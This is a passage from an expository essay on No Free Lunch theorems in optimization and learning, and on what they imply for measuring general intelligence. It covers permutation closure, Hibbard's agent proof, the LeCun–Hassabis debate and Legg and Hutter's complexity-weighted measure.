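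Block uniform weightings are even rarer. The pharmacist's eight weights must sum to 1, so seven can vary freely. A block uniform weighting has only four distinct weights, one per block, and three of these can vary freely. The block uniform weightings therefore form a three-dimensional slice of a seven-dimensional space, and a weighting picked at random has zero probability of falling in that slice. Igel and Toussaint call this random choice a "general and realistic scenario".

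The counts are correct, but they are weak evidence about real problems, because no one draws a set of problems at random from all possible sets. McDermott cites Whitley and Watson, who point out in reply that any particular set is just as improbable, including the set of problems people want to solve. Treating all sets as equally likely repeats the questionable step of treating all problems as equally likely. Igel and Toussaint recognize this difficulty for sets and ask what would follow if the closed sets were the relevant ones. McDermott notes that they then use nearly the same argument for weightings.

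A small departure from block uniformity can create only a small free lunch, though the theorem doesn't quantify it. Starting from equal weights of 12.5%, moving one percentage point from "1, 0, 0" to "0, 0, 1" lowers the fixed-order optimizer's chance of finding a working mixture in two tests from 75% to 74% and raises the reverse optimizer's to 76%. In general, if performance lies between 0 and 1, moving a total share s of the weight can create a gap of at most 2s between two tied optimizers. Real weightings could therefore all violate block uniformity and still leave optimizers nearly equal.

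### Limits on steepness and on local optima

A better argument than counting starts from properties real problems might have. Igel and Toussaint consider search spaces in which some pairs of points are neighbors and others are not. A rearrangement can move values between any points, whether or not they are neighbors, so a rule about neighbors usually excludes some rearrangements of problems that it allows.

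A limit on steepness, the largest difference in value between neighbors, can keep a set of problems from being closed under rearrangement. Suppose neighbors must differ by less than 10 in every problem in the set, and one of these problems has highest and lowest values that differ by 10. Some rearrangement of that problem puts those two values next to each other. The rearranged problem breaks the limit, so it is not in the set.

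In a small example, a pharmacist can test a low, a medium and a high dose of one drug, each with a grade of 0, 1 or 2. There are 27 possible problems, each assigning grades to the three doses. In 17 of them, neighboring doses differ by at most one grade, which rules out "0, 2, 1", for instance. If those 17 problems are equally likely, testing the low and high doses finds the top grade of 2 in eight of them, while testing the low and medium doses finds it in seven. The medium dose is a slightly worse second test because its grade is likely to be similar to the low dose's.

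A limit on the number of *local minima* has a similar effect. A local minimum is a point whose neighbors all have higher values. If the points are strings of n bits, and two strings are neighbors when they differ in one bit, a function can have up to 2^(n−1) local minima, half of all points. The parity function, which is 1 if the input has an even number of 1s and 0 if it has an odd number, reaches this maximum because the neighbors of a point with value 0 all have value 1. Its values can be rearranged to give a function with fewer local minima, so a set that includes the rearranged function but excludes the parity function is not closed.

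The six functions with two 1s in the table show how an optimizer could use such a ban. Two of them, f6 and f9, have two local minima each, with their 1s at opposite corners. Suppose an optimizer has found a 1 at 00 and is looking for the other. If all six functions are equally likely, the other 1 is at each of the remaining points with probability 1/3. If the ban removes f6 and f9, it must be at a neighbor, 01 or 10, so testing either one succeeds half the time and testing 11 always fails.

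Igel and Toussaint add that the limit needs to hold for only one component of the search space. If a chemist varies temperature, pressure and catalyst, it is enough that small changes in temperature never cause the largest possible change in yield.

The definition of a problem type can also exclude rearrangements. McDermott reports that Igel and Toussaint, Koehler and others showed that common types such as the traveling salesman problem are not closed under rearrangement. With ten cities, 45 distances determine the lengths of all 181,440 round trips. Shuffling those lengths among the trips would usually give an assignment that no set of distances could produce. These proofs do not settle the empirical question of whether the weightings we meet in practice have enough structure for large free lunches.

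### An uneven weighting does not name a winner

Wolpert warns that unequal weights alone don't justify any particular optimizer. He supports this with another theorem, which averages over all possible weightings of problems instead of all possible problems. Every optimizer again gets the same result.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping any two of the pharmacist's eight problems leaves the set of all weightings unchanged, so if every weighting counts equally, each problem's average weight is 1/8. An optimizer's performance is a sum of weights times results, so its average over all weightings equals its performance under the average weighting. That weighting is uniform, so the original theorem applies.

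By the same symmetry, each weighting that favors the fixed-order optimizer over the reverse one has a mirror image that reverses each problem and favors the reverse optimizer by the same amount. Almost every weighting may allow a free lunch, but different ones favor different optimizers, and the advantages cancel out across all weightings.

But the average gives every weighting the same importance, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to this. Someone who believes that neighboring points tend to have similar values has no reason to give equal importance to weightings in which they tend to differ. Wolpert's theorem shows that such a belief is necessary, but not that it is unreasonable.

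### Almost no free lunch

McDermott reports that Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener also objected to using the set of all problems as a standard, because it contains many unnatural functions that would never arise in practice. In 2002 they proved a weaker result for more realistic cases, the "almost no free lunch" theorem. For every problem an optimizer handles well, there are many similar problems, barely more complicated, on which it fails badly.

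The theorem's search space is all strings of n bits, which is about a billion points when n = 30. In that case, for any problem f, there are other problems that differ from f at no more than 2^10 = 1,024 points and on which the optimizer has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the best value within 1,024 tests.

The proof puts a new peak at a point the optimizer is unlikely to test. It first divides the billion points into 2^20 groups (about a million) of 1,024 points each. In 1,024 tests the optimizer can visit at most 1,024 groups, so even if it makes random choices, there must be a group it visits with probability at most 1,024/2^20 = 1/1,024. The proof then changes f by placing a new highest value somewhere in that group. Until the optimizer tests a point in the group, it gets the same values as before and behaves the same way. The new problem is also easy to describe, because its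 description only adds the peak's location, which takes 30 bits, and its height to the description of f.

The theorem rules out an optimizer that quickly solves every problem with a short description, but it doesn't make all optimizers equal. Blind search does even worse on a single hidden peak, with about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in 1,024 tests. An optimizer can also beat blind search on f itself and on many other simple problems.

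### Ties under one performance measure

Igel and Toussaint's theorem concerns whether all optimizers tie under every performance measure at once. If a weighting is not block uniform, some measure must separate two optimizers, but nobody may care about that measure. The one in their proof, for example, rewards a single exact sequence of values.

Under a fixed measure, optimizers can also tie on sets of problems that are not closed. Suppose the pharmacist faces "0, 0, 1", "0, 1, 0", "1, 0, 0" and "0, 1, 1" with equal probability. This set is not closed, because "1, 0, 1" and "1, 1, 0" are missing. Every optimizer has a 3/4 chance of finding a working mixture in two tests, because it fails only on the problem where the untested mixture is the only one that works. If the pharmacist instead counts the working mixtures found in two tests, the optimizers no longer all tie. Testing mixtures 1 and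 2 finds a total of three over the four problems, while testing 2 and 3 finds four.

Griffiths and Orponen studied a measure of this kind, the highest value found in the first k tests. According to Everitt and colleagues, the conditions for a tie under this measure are much more intricate than closure under permutation. Proving that a set is not closed therefore doesn't guarantee a free lunch under the measure a tester has chosen, though this doesn't contradict the theorem.

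Ties are also easier to get when only a few optimizers are compared. On the two problems "0, 0, 1" and "1, 0, 0", the fixed-order and reverse optimizers both get the vectors (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), once each, so they tie under every measure even though the set is not closed. The adaptive optimizer, which starts with mixture 2, gets (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so it does not tie with them under every measure. Whitley and Rowe call such results "focused" No Free Lunch theorems. McDermott argues that they add little in practice. They guarantee that blind search beats a given optimizer on some problems, which was already known, but not that anyone wants to solve those problems.

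### Infinite and continuous search spaces

Two papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about continuous problems. *Continuous Lunches are Free!* (Auger and Teytaud, 2007) concludes that there is no No Free Lunch theorem for continuous search spaces. *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) proves a version of the theorem for search spaces of any size, including continuous ones.

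Rowe and colleagues reach their result by removing probability from the theorem. They show, roughly, that for any two optimizers and any problem f, there is another problem on which the second optimizer gets exactly the same results as the first gets on f. A set of problems has this symmetry if and only if it is closed under permutation. Infinite spaces require extra technical conditions. On an endless list of points, for example, an optimizer that tests only the even-numbered ones can go on forever without reaching the rest.

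Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, traces the disagreement to a requirement that functions be *measurable*. Roughly, a function is measurable if the set of points where it is below any given level has a well-defined length. The functions people normally write down are measurable, and probability theory needs measurability to define averages. But Vose proves that if a set of measurable functions on the interval from 0 to 1 is closed under permutation, each function in it is constant, except perhaps on a set of points with zero total length.

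His proof starts with a function that has low values on one part of the interval and high values on another, both of positive length. A permutation of the points can move the low values to a set so irregular that it has no well-defined length. The rearranged function is then not measurable, so the original set of functions was not closed under permutation.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what the theorem should say than about the mathematics. Rowe and colleagues accept that Auger and Teytaud's conclusion holds for the probabilistic version of the theorem, but see it as a failure of the probabilistic framework. The probabilistic version is the relevant one for a score that averages performance.

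Alabert and colleagues agree with Auger and Teytaud's conclusion but found a gap in the proof, where Auger and Teytaud confuse the randomness of the problem with that of the optimizer. Alabert and colleagues also note that two of the proof's assumptions exclude their own two examples of ties. Measurability rules out functions with an independent value at every point, and a condition called a "proper median" rules out constant functions. Their own theorem requires a tie under every performance measure. They left open whether more ties are possible if only the lowest value found matters.

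### A 2026 experiment with testing orders

Most work on these conditions consists of proofs, but in March 2026 Sroka's *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* tested them by computer. Sroka tried all 24 fixed orders of testing four points on each of the 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to those points. For each combination, Sroka counted the tests needed to find the minimum value of 0, recording four tests for the function that is 1 everywhere. Every order needed exactly 30 tests in total across the 16 functions, as the theorem predicts.

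Sroka then built two modified benchmarks by replacing functions with sums and differences of others. Average performance fell by about 0.33 on both, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change was highly significant in an analysis of variance (p ≈ 4 × 10^−44). Sroka interprets the results as "local" violations of the theorem, which still holds globally.

That interpretation has two problems. The statistical test compares the average over all 24 orders on one benchmark with the same average on another, so it shows that the benchmarks have different scores, but not that any order beats any other. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the modified sets are still closed under permutation, which is the condition that matters most.

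Sroka also seems to have scored the modified functions incorrectly. In one example, the sum of 0010 and 1001 is 1011, a function already in the original set. Sroka reports that the order 1, 3, 4, 2 needs four tests on 1011 but only three on the sum, even though they are the same function and must need the same number of tests. The order needs one test on 0010 and two on 1001, so the reported three appears to be the total for the two parts. Most of the other sums and differences listed in the paper also equal the functions they replace, so the drop in performance probably comes from the scoring rather than from harder problems.

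For larger problems, Sroka sampled functions from three classes: balanced functions, with about as many 0s as 1s; strongly unbalanced functions; and symmetric functions, whose value depends only on the number of 1s in the input. Each order was limited to four test points. At size 10, the gap between the best and worst orders was more than 18% for balanced functions and 12% to 15% for symmetric ones. At size 30, gaps reached 22 to 30 percentage points.

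The samples were small, with about 17 functions per class at sizes 10 and 30, five at size 50 and one at size 100. With so few functions, some orders would do better than others by luck even under a uniform weighting. At size 100 the gap was 19.4% for the symmetric function, but different orders nearly always perform differently on a single function, which is consistent with the theorem. A stronger test would choose the best order on one sample and check whether it still performs best on new functions from the same class.

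## What does the theorem imply for scores of general intelligence?

The theorem covers optimizers that never test the same point twice, but an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework can keep repeating a rewarding action. A sensible agent may therefore beat a foolish one even when environments are weighted equally, depending on which environments are included.

### Two levers and ten pulls

Suppose an agent gets ten pulls on a machine with two levers. Each lever gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, so there are four possible machines, and all four are equally likely.

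Three agents play. The sensible agent starts with lever 1, stays with a lever that gives a reward and leaves one that doesn't. The contrary agent also starts with lever 1, but it leaves after a reward and stays otherwise. The random agent tosses a coin before every pull.

| Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Sensible agent | Random agent (expected) | Contrary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never pays | never pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
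| never pays | always pays | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| always pays | never pays | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| always pays | always pays | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 7.25 | 5 | 2.75 |

Without the assumption that the levers stay the same, each reward can depend in any way on the whole history. If the machine has no randomness, the earlier pulls determine the earlier rewards, so the history is the list of pulls so far. There are two possible lists after one pull, four after two, and 1,024 after ten, which makes 2,046 in total. Each machine gives one of two rewards after each list, so there are 2^2046 possible machines, a number with 616 digits.

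If all these machines have equal weight, the three agents tie. In one game, the sensible agent encounters only ten of the 2,046 lists, one per pull. A particular sequence of ten rewards fixes the machine's rewards for those ten lists and leaves the other 2,036 free, so exactly 2^2036 machines produce that sequence. The count is the same for the contrary agent. Across all the machines, both agents therefore get each of the 1,024 reward sequences equally often, and their total reward averages 5. The random agent also averages 5, because the tie extends to agents that choose randomly, as it did for optimizers.

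Even after lever 1 pays nine times in a row, the sensible agent has no reason to pull it again, because exactly half of all the machines that would have paid those nine times pay on the tenth pull.

The full set includes machines that suit the contrary agent. One pays on the first pull and after that only when the agent switches levers. The contrary agent collects 10 on this machine and the sensible agent collects 5. On another machine, which pays on the first pull and after that only when the agent repeats its previous choice, the totals are reversed. Switching after a success can make sense in real life too, as when a berry picker strips a bush and moves on to another.

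Anti-cross-validation is machine learning's version of the contrary agent. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher compares several algorithms on data held back from training and picks the one that predicts best. In anti-cross-validation, the researcher picks the one that predicts worst. Wolpert points out that the two methods perform equally well unless one makes an assumption about the problems.

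Assuming that levers stay the same therefore favors some environments over others, because it gives four machines a quarter of the weight each and the rest none. A much weaker preference also breaks the tie. If the four stable machines share a fraction s of the weight, and the full set shares the remainder equally, the sensible agent averages 5 + 2.25s and the contrary agent 5 − 2.25s. With s = 10%, the averages are 5.225 and 4.775. If that 10% went instead to the machine that rewards switching, the contrary agent would be ahead.

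### Hibbard's proof for agents

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proved a general result of this kind in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). Hibbard models an environment as a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states that the agent can't observe directly. In each state, each action leads to a particular next state, observation and reward. The four stable lever machines are the simplest case, with one state, two actions and two possible rewards.

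Hibbard gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states. Machines of different sizes can have different weights, and large machines can count for more than small ones. Each size can also have its own time limit and weights for early and late rewards.

Hibbard's Proposition 2 adds the condition that a machine can never be in the same state twice. Under this condition, every agent's score is exactly the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the score is 0.5, or five payments in ten pulls.

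The proof compares machines that are nearly identical:

1. Choose a state and an action. Sort the machines into groups whose members differ only in the reward for that action in that state. Each group has one member for each possible reward. Changing a reward doesn't affect which states follow each other, so all members satisfy the condition if one does.
2. Until an agent takes that action in that state, it sees the same things on every machine in the group. It therefore has the same chance of getting there, at the same step, on all of them.
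3. When it gets there, it receives each possible reward on exactly one machine in the group. Its average reward at that moment is the average of all possible rewards.
4. This is true for every state, action and step. The weights for early and late rewards sum to 1, so the agent's total score is also that average.

The second step fails if a machine can return to an earlier state, because the agent learns the reward on its first visit and can use that knowledge on the next. On a one-state lever machine, the sensible agent keeps pulling a lever that gives a reward of 1 but leaves a lever that gives 0 after one pull, so it collects good rewards more often than bad ones. Hibbard's condition prevents this for agents, as the ban on repeated tests does for optimizers.

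All agents tie again if the machine's rewards can change from pull to pull. Suppose the machine moves to a new state after every pull, so that each of the ten pulls has its own pair of rewards, one for each lever. There are then 20 rewards to set, which allows 2^20 machines, about a million. If all these machines count equally, lever 1's reward on the third pull is no guide to its reward on the fourth, and every agent averages 5 again.

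Hibbard argues that the real universe meets the condition. By one physicist's estimate it contains at most 10^90 bits of information, so it has a finite number of states. By the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always under way, so the universe never repeats a state.

Agents need not tie in the real universe, however, because the tie also requires equal weights. The million clock machines include four whose levers each pay the same amount on every pull. Those four never repeat a state either, since the clock keeps moving, but the sensible agent still averages 7.25 on them. Hibbard also attributes the tie to the weights, writing that "environments must be weighted to enable agents to predict the future from the past." People cope with a world that never repeats exactly by noticing when a situation resembles an earlier one, and a useful measure has to favor environments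 where such resemblances help.

### Why a useful score must favor some environments

These results support a short argument about any cross-domain score:

1. The score is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments.
2. The weights treat environments alike if they differ only in which reward follows which history.
3. Under such weights, every agent gets the same score.
4. So a score that can tell agents apart must give some of these environments more weight than others.

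Replacing the sum with either of Hernández-Orallo's two alternatives, the agent's worst result or its best, still gives the three agents equal scores. Across the 2^2046 lever machines, each has a worst result of 0 and a best result of 10.

Some other formulas give a random agent a different score from the rest. Suppose an agent gets one pull on a machine with two levers, each of which pays 0 or 1, so there are four possible machines. An agent that always chooses lever 1 gets 0 on two of them and 1 on the other two, while a random agent has expected rewards of 0, ½, ½ and 1. If the score is the number of machines on which an agent's expected reward is at least ½, the random agent gets 3 and the other agent gets 2. But this formula favors hedging, and any two agents that make no random choices still tie.

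A score can also penalize agents for the time or energy they use, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's "efficient" optimization. Scores can then differ between agents even when all environments have equal weight, because the theorem doesn't account for resource use. But thinking doesn't raise average reward under those weights, so the highest score goes to an agent that does almost no thinking, such as one that always pulls lever 1. An equally weighted score can therefore still rank agents by how little time or energy they use, but not by how much reward they get.

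Most of the disagreement is about the assumption of equal treatment. The assumption makes experience worthless, even though it looks neutral. A designer can drop it and still be even-handed in other ways. The set of four stable machines favors neither lever, since swapping levers 1 and 2 gives the same four machines. It also favors neither paying nor not paying. A score based on these machines still separates the sensible agent from the contrary one by 4.5 points out of 10. The designer gives up only impartiality between machines whose levers stay the same and machines whose levers change.

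In an endless game, equal treatment requires giving every predictable environment a weight of zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, equal treatment makes every list of n rewards equally likely, so each has a probability of 2^−n. A predictable environment, meaning one without randomness, always gives a particular deterministic agent the same list, so its weight can't exceed 2^−n. This is true for every n, so the weight must be zero. Legg and Hutter give every environment in their sum a weight above zero, including the predictable ones, so their measure is incompatible with equal treatment.

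The third claim is a theorem, but it holds only for a complete set of environments. A tester who gives equal weight to 200 benchmark tasks won't see all agents get the same score, because the list leaves out nearly all the rearranged versions of those tasks. Every practical test of AI favors some environments, even if its designers don't describe this as choosing weights.

The argument shows that a score must favor some environments but, like Wolpert's theorem about averages over all weightings, it doesn't show which ones. A score can also favor some environments too strongly. In the same paper as the tie, Hibbard proves that an unlucky choice of programming language can make nearly all of Legg and Hutter's score depend on one environment.

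### Does the theorem rule out general intelligence?

Some researchers draw a much stronger conclusion. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, wrote that the No Free Lunch theorem shows there is no such thing as general intelligence. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI somewhat smarter than people repeatedly improves itself.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards has made a more careful version of the argument. In a 2022 interview, he said it is mathematically impossible for a system to be good at every possible task, including bizarre ones that nobody needs a computer to do. He knew of no proof that this is impossible for the tasks people do care about, and he accepted humans as evidence that human-level generality is possible. He still expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation. He based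 this on experiments rather than the theorem, since the trained networks of the time transferred well to related tasks but not to everything.

The best-known dispute is between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because it refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialized. People are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to search through many sequences of moves.

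In December 2025 Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He agreed that, in practice, the No Free Lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. His model was the Turing machine, a mathematical description of a computer that can run any program, and he considered both human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game.

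"Capable of learning anything computable" can mean that a brain could carry out any computation if it had the right program and unlimited memory. An ordinary laptop could do the same, but the hard part of learning is finding the right program from limited experience.

It can also mean that a single learner would eventually succeed in every computable environment, which is false. A lever machine could calculate which lever a certain agent will pull next and pay only on the other one. If the agent is a computer program that makes no random choices, this machine is computable too. The agent never earns anything, however much time and memory it has, while an agent that always made the opposite choice would win every time. Hibbard describes a similar environment, based on a finite table of an agent's behavior, that defeats even the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and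 Hutter's measure. This counterexample doesn't depend on weighting environments equally. It rules out an agent that succeeds in every computable environment, but it doesn't rule out one that succeeds in nearly all the environments that matter.

The two men agreed more in their forecasts than in their definitions. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that both considered the large language models of the time insufficient for human-level intelligence.

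### Fixing the definition or changing the goal

LeCun and three coauthors developed his position in a February 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that the Turing machine comparison misses the point. Even if brains are approximately universal computers, which they doubt, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

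The paper groups definitions of AGI by how they fail. It considers definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because they apply the word "general" to something that is not general. It considers definitions that cover every computable task, such as Legg and Hutter's, infeasible, and cites the No Free Lunch theorem. It then restates the theorem in terms of energy: if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount per task approaches zero.

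The energy argument is separate from the theorem, which sets no limit on energy or memory. Agents with unlimited amounts of both still tie under equal weights. The energy argument also assumes that a system has to spread its effort evenly. If the tasks have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten make up 99.9% of the total, and a system can spend all its energy on those. Hibbard notes that in Legg and Hutter's measure, a finite number of environments always determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Their definition also doesn't require strong performance everywhere, since it assigns every agent a score, high or low.

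Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue for specialists. They reason that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, so a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a protein specialist at predicting structures. They cite the dramatic gains of AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialized protein-structure system, and "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a network worse at another.

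Whether this is true of a given pair of tasks is an empirical matter. Under equal weights, specialists have no advantage over generalists, because all systems score the same. Under unequal weights, the result depends on how much the tasks have in common and how large the system is. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a post on an online forum, replies that with enough resources, a single large system could contain all the specialized algorithms. Specialists also run out of room to improve, since accuracy in arithmetic, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for something similar when they exempt systems that specialize internally, for example by routing each query to a different part of the network. The disagreement is then partly about whether a collection of specialists within one system counts as a general system.

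Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They require the tasks humans can't do to have "utility" so as to exclude endless useless ones, but they don't define utility and say its exact definition is largely independent of their argument.

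The theorem is relevant to measuring intelligence. One system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, and another the reverse, so their ranking by speed depends on how much each kind of task counts. If every rearranged task counted, no system would learn faster than any other, because there would be nothing to learn. "Utility" therefore plays the same role as the weights in Legg and Hutter's sum, and someone still has to specify it.

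### The claim proves too much

*Proving too much* is a standard objection to an argument whose reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* makes this objection to the claim that the theorem prevents machines from being intelligent. The human brain is also a physical system that learns from data, so the theorem applies to it as much as to any computer. Yet people do science and build aircraft, so the theorem can't prevent a machine from doing at least as well.

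The objection is decisive against anyone who thinks the theorem stops machines at or below the human level. It has less force against LeCun, who accepts that the reasoning applies to people and concludes that they aren't general either. But his conclusion denies machines only a generality that humans also lack, so it doesn't rule out AI that surpasses people. Goldfeder and colleagues in fact want systems that do so at every human task.

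Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "general." In the same month, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) assumed in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that humans are generally intelligent. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concluded that "by reasonable standards" some AI systems already are too. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the complaint that they are arguing about semantics, and answer that a field's name for its goal affects what researchers try to build. They add that treating humans as the model of generality leads to machines that merely imitate people.

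### Generality as a matter of degree

The other common reply is that general intelligence never meant success on all conceivable problems. Legg and Hutter's informal definition mentions only "a wide range of environments". AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, points out that an AGI has to perform well only in our universe.

Yudkowsky developed this reply in detail in his answer to Chollet, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk.) He compares several ways to predict a sequence of coin flips:

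- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician, estimates the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about 67%. The rule nearly matches the fixed rule on the 73% coin after a few hundred flips, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
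- A person can also notice order. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a 1/3 chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty.

If every sequence is equally likely, the three predictors predict the next flip equally well, as in the learning theorem. But among the orderly sequences that our universe tends to produce, each predictor handles a wider range than the one before. Yudkowsky concludes that some systems are more general than others relative to our universe, even though none is more general relative to all logical possibilities. People can work on the Moon, where they did not evolve, because past experience is a guide to the future there too, but they would fail in a universe where it wasn't.

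This reply defeats Chollet's inference from the theorem if our universe has the kind of order Yudkowsky describes. But it doesn't produce a complete ranking of agents. The coin predictors are easy to rank because each one does almost as well as its predecessor in the environments where that predecessor does best. A person and a dolphin are harder to compare because each fails at things the other does easily.

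Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that general intelligence comes in degrees and that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment. But they see no non-arbitrary way to combine all the goals and environments into one scale. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, they expect another, about equally plausible model to give a very different number. Their view goes beyond the theorem, which requires some preference among environments but doesn't show, as they claim, that several incompatible preferences are about equally reasonable.

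A different theorem could also limit generality more severely. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum post, dismisses the existing theorems because nobody needs to succeed in all environments. But it suggests that extending intelligence to new domains may be very hard for some deeper reason. A theorem showing this would have to apply to the environments that people actually face.

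### Problems that nobody thinks of

LeCun also questions how people decide which problems matter. In an earlier interview, he considered the roughly one million nerve fibers that run from one eye to the brain, and treated each as either on or off. The brain can then receive 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A pattern detector answers yes or no to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible detectors. LeCun said that the visual cortex can compute only a minuscule fraction of them.

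LeCun also imagined a surgeon who reconnects the fibers in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, but points close together in the world now arrive far apart in the brain. He was sure that even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well this way, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbors. The surgeon's change is much like the rearrangements of problems considered in the No Free Lunch theorems. A score that weights all such rearrangements equally would count scrambled vision as much as ordinary vision, and by that standard human sight is very narrow.

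According to LeCun, people don't notice this narrowness because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. They seem general to themselves because they are general across everything they can conceive of. He compared this to how we describe a container of gas. We use a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the motions of the individual molecules as heat, but those motions could have a strong structure that we aren't built to perceive.

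The count of detectors is weaker evidence than it appears. A machine with 10^15 bits of storage could implement at most 2^(10^15) of the 2^(2^1,000,000) possible detectors, which is also a vanishingly small share because 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits. Every device that could ever exist would be "ridiculously specialized", in LeCun's phrase, so the count can't be used to compare them. It also gives all detectors equal importance, although nearly all of them are patternless lists of yes and no that few people would have any use for.

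The point about imagination is harder to dismiss, because the people who design a score can give weight only to tasks they have thought of. If a useful kind of structure lies outside human perception, their test will give it a weight of zero, and an AI that could exploit it will get no credit. People do discover some of these gaps. Scientists detected the high-pitched calls that bats use to navigate only once they had suitable microphones, and a test designer today could easily include an echolocation task.

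## What changes if simpler environments count for more?

If simple environments count for more, agents no longer all tie, and a single score can cover every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter's measure does this by halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description.

The weights can total at most 1, which rules out equal weights for an infinite list of environments and also restricts unequal ones. At most 100 environments can have a weight of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a weight of one millionth or more. The weights must therefore shrink toward zero along the list, whatever its order. The designer can only choose which environments receive most of the weight.

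### Complexity as program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, called the *reference machine*.

Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a string of a million 1s, which has low complexity because "one million ones" describes it completely. A record of a million coin tosses would probably need a description about a million bits long. The first million digits of pi look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them.

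Most objects are complex because there are few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The same is true of problems, since a problem is a list of values. Everitt and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why search is so hard when all problems get equal weight, since almost all of the weight then goes to problems without a pattern.

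Switching to another reference machine changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. That number can still be large enough to affect a ranking.

### From program lengths to weights

The natural weight for an object of complexity K is 2^−K, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs. To keep the total weight finite, no program can be the beginning of another. The four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. Tossing a coin for each bit produces them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. Any series of tosses can begin with at most one such program, so the total cannot exceed 1 however long the list is, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

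Everitt and colleagues define the *universal distribution* over problems as

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f | X, Y))

The bar means that the program receives the search space X and the set of values Y as inputs, which don't count toward its length. The constant c makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose a pharmacist has 1,000 mixtures that either work or don't, and the program for "every mixture works" takes 20 bits. Ignoring c, this problem has a weight of about one in a million. Under equal weights, its weight would be 2^−1000, or about 10^−301.

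A second definition gives nearly the same weights. It sets an object's weight to the probability that the reference machine produces the object when given random coin tosses as its program. This counts every program for the object, not just the shortest. By the coding theorem, as stated in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the two weights differ by at most a constant factor that depends only on the machine. Programs at least k bits longer than the shortest one contribute a share of at most a constant times 2^−k, so many long programs together can't outweigh a short one by much.

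The coin-toss version also provides an argument for these weights. If some unknown program generated the problem, Everitt and colleagues consider it more natural to treat programs evenly than to treat problems evenly. Applying the principle of indifference to programs gives problems very unequal weights, because simple problems have short programs, which random tosses produce more often than long ones.

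### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter apply the same weights to environments:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(agent, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. The measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then part of each environment, so the measure needs no separate rule for weighting them.

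Legg and Hutter begin their argument for the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, a test-taker may be asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence tests already reward using the razor, and that a formal measure should do so on average.

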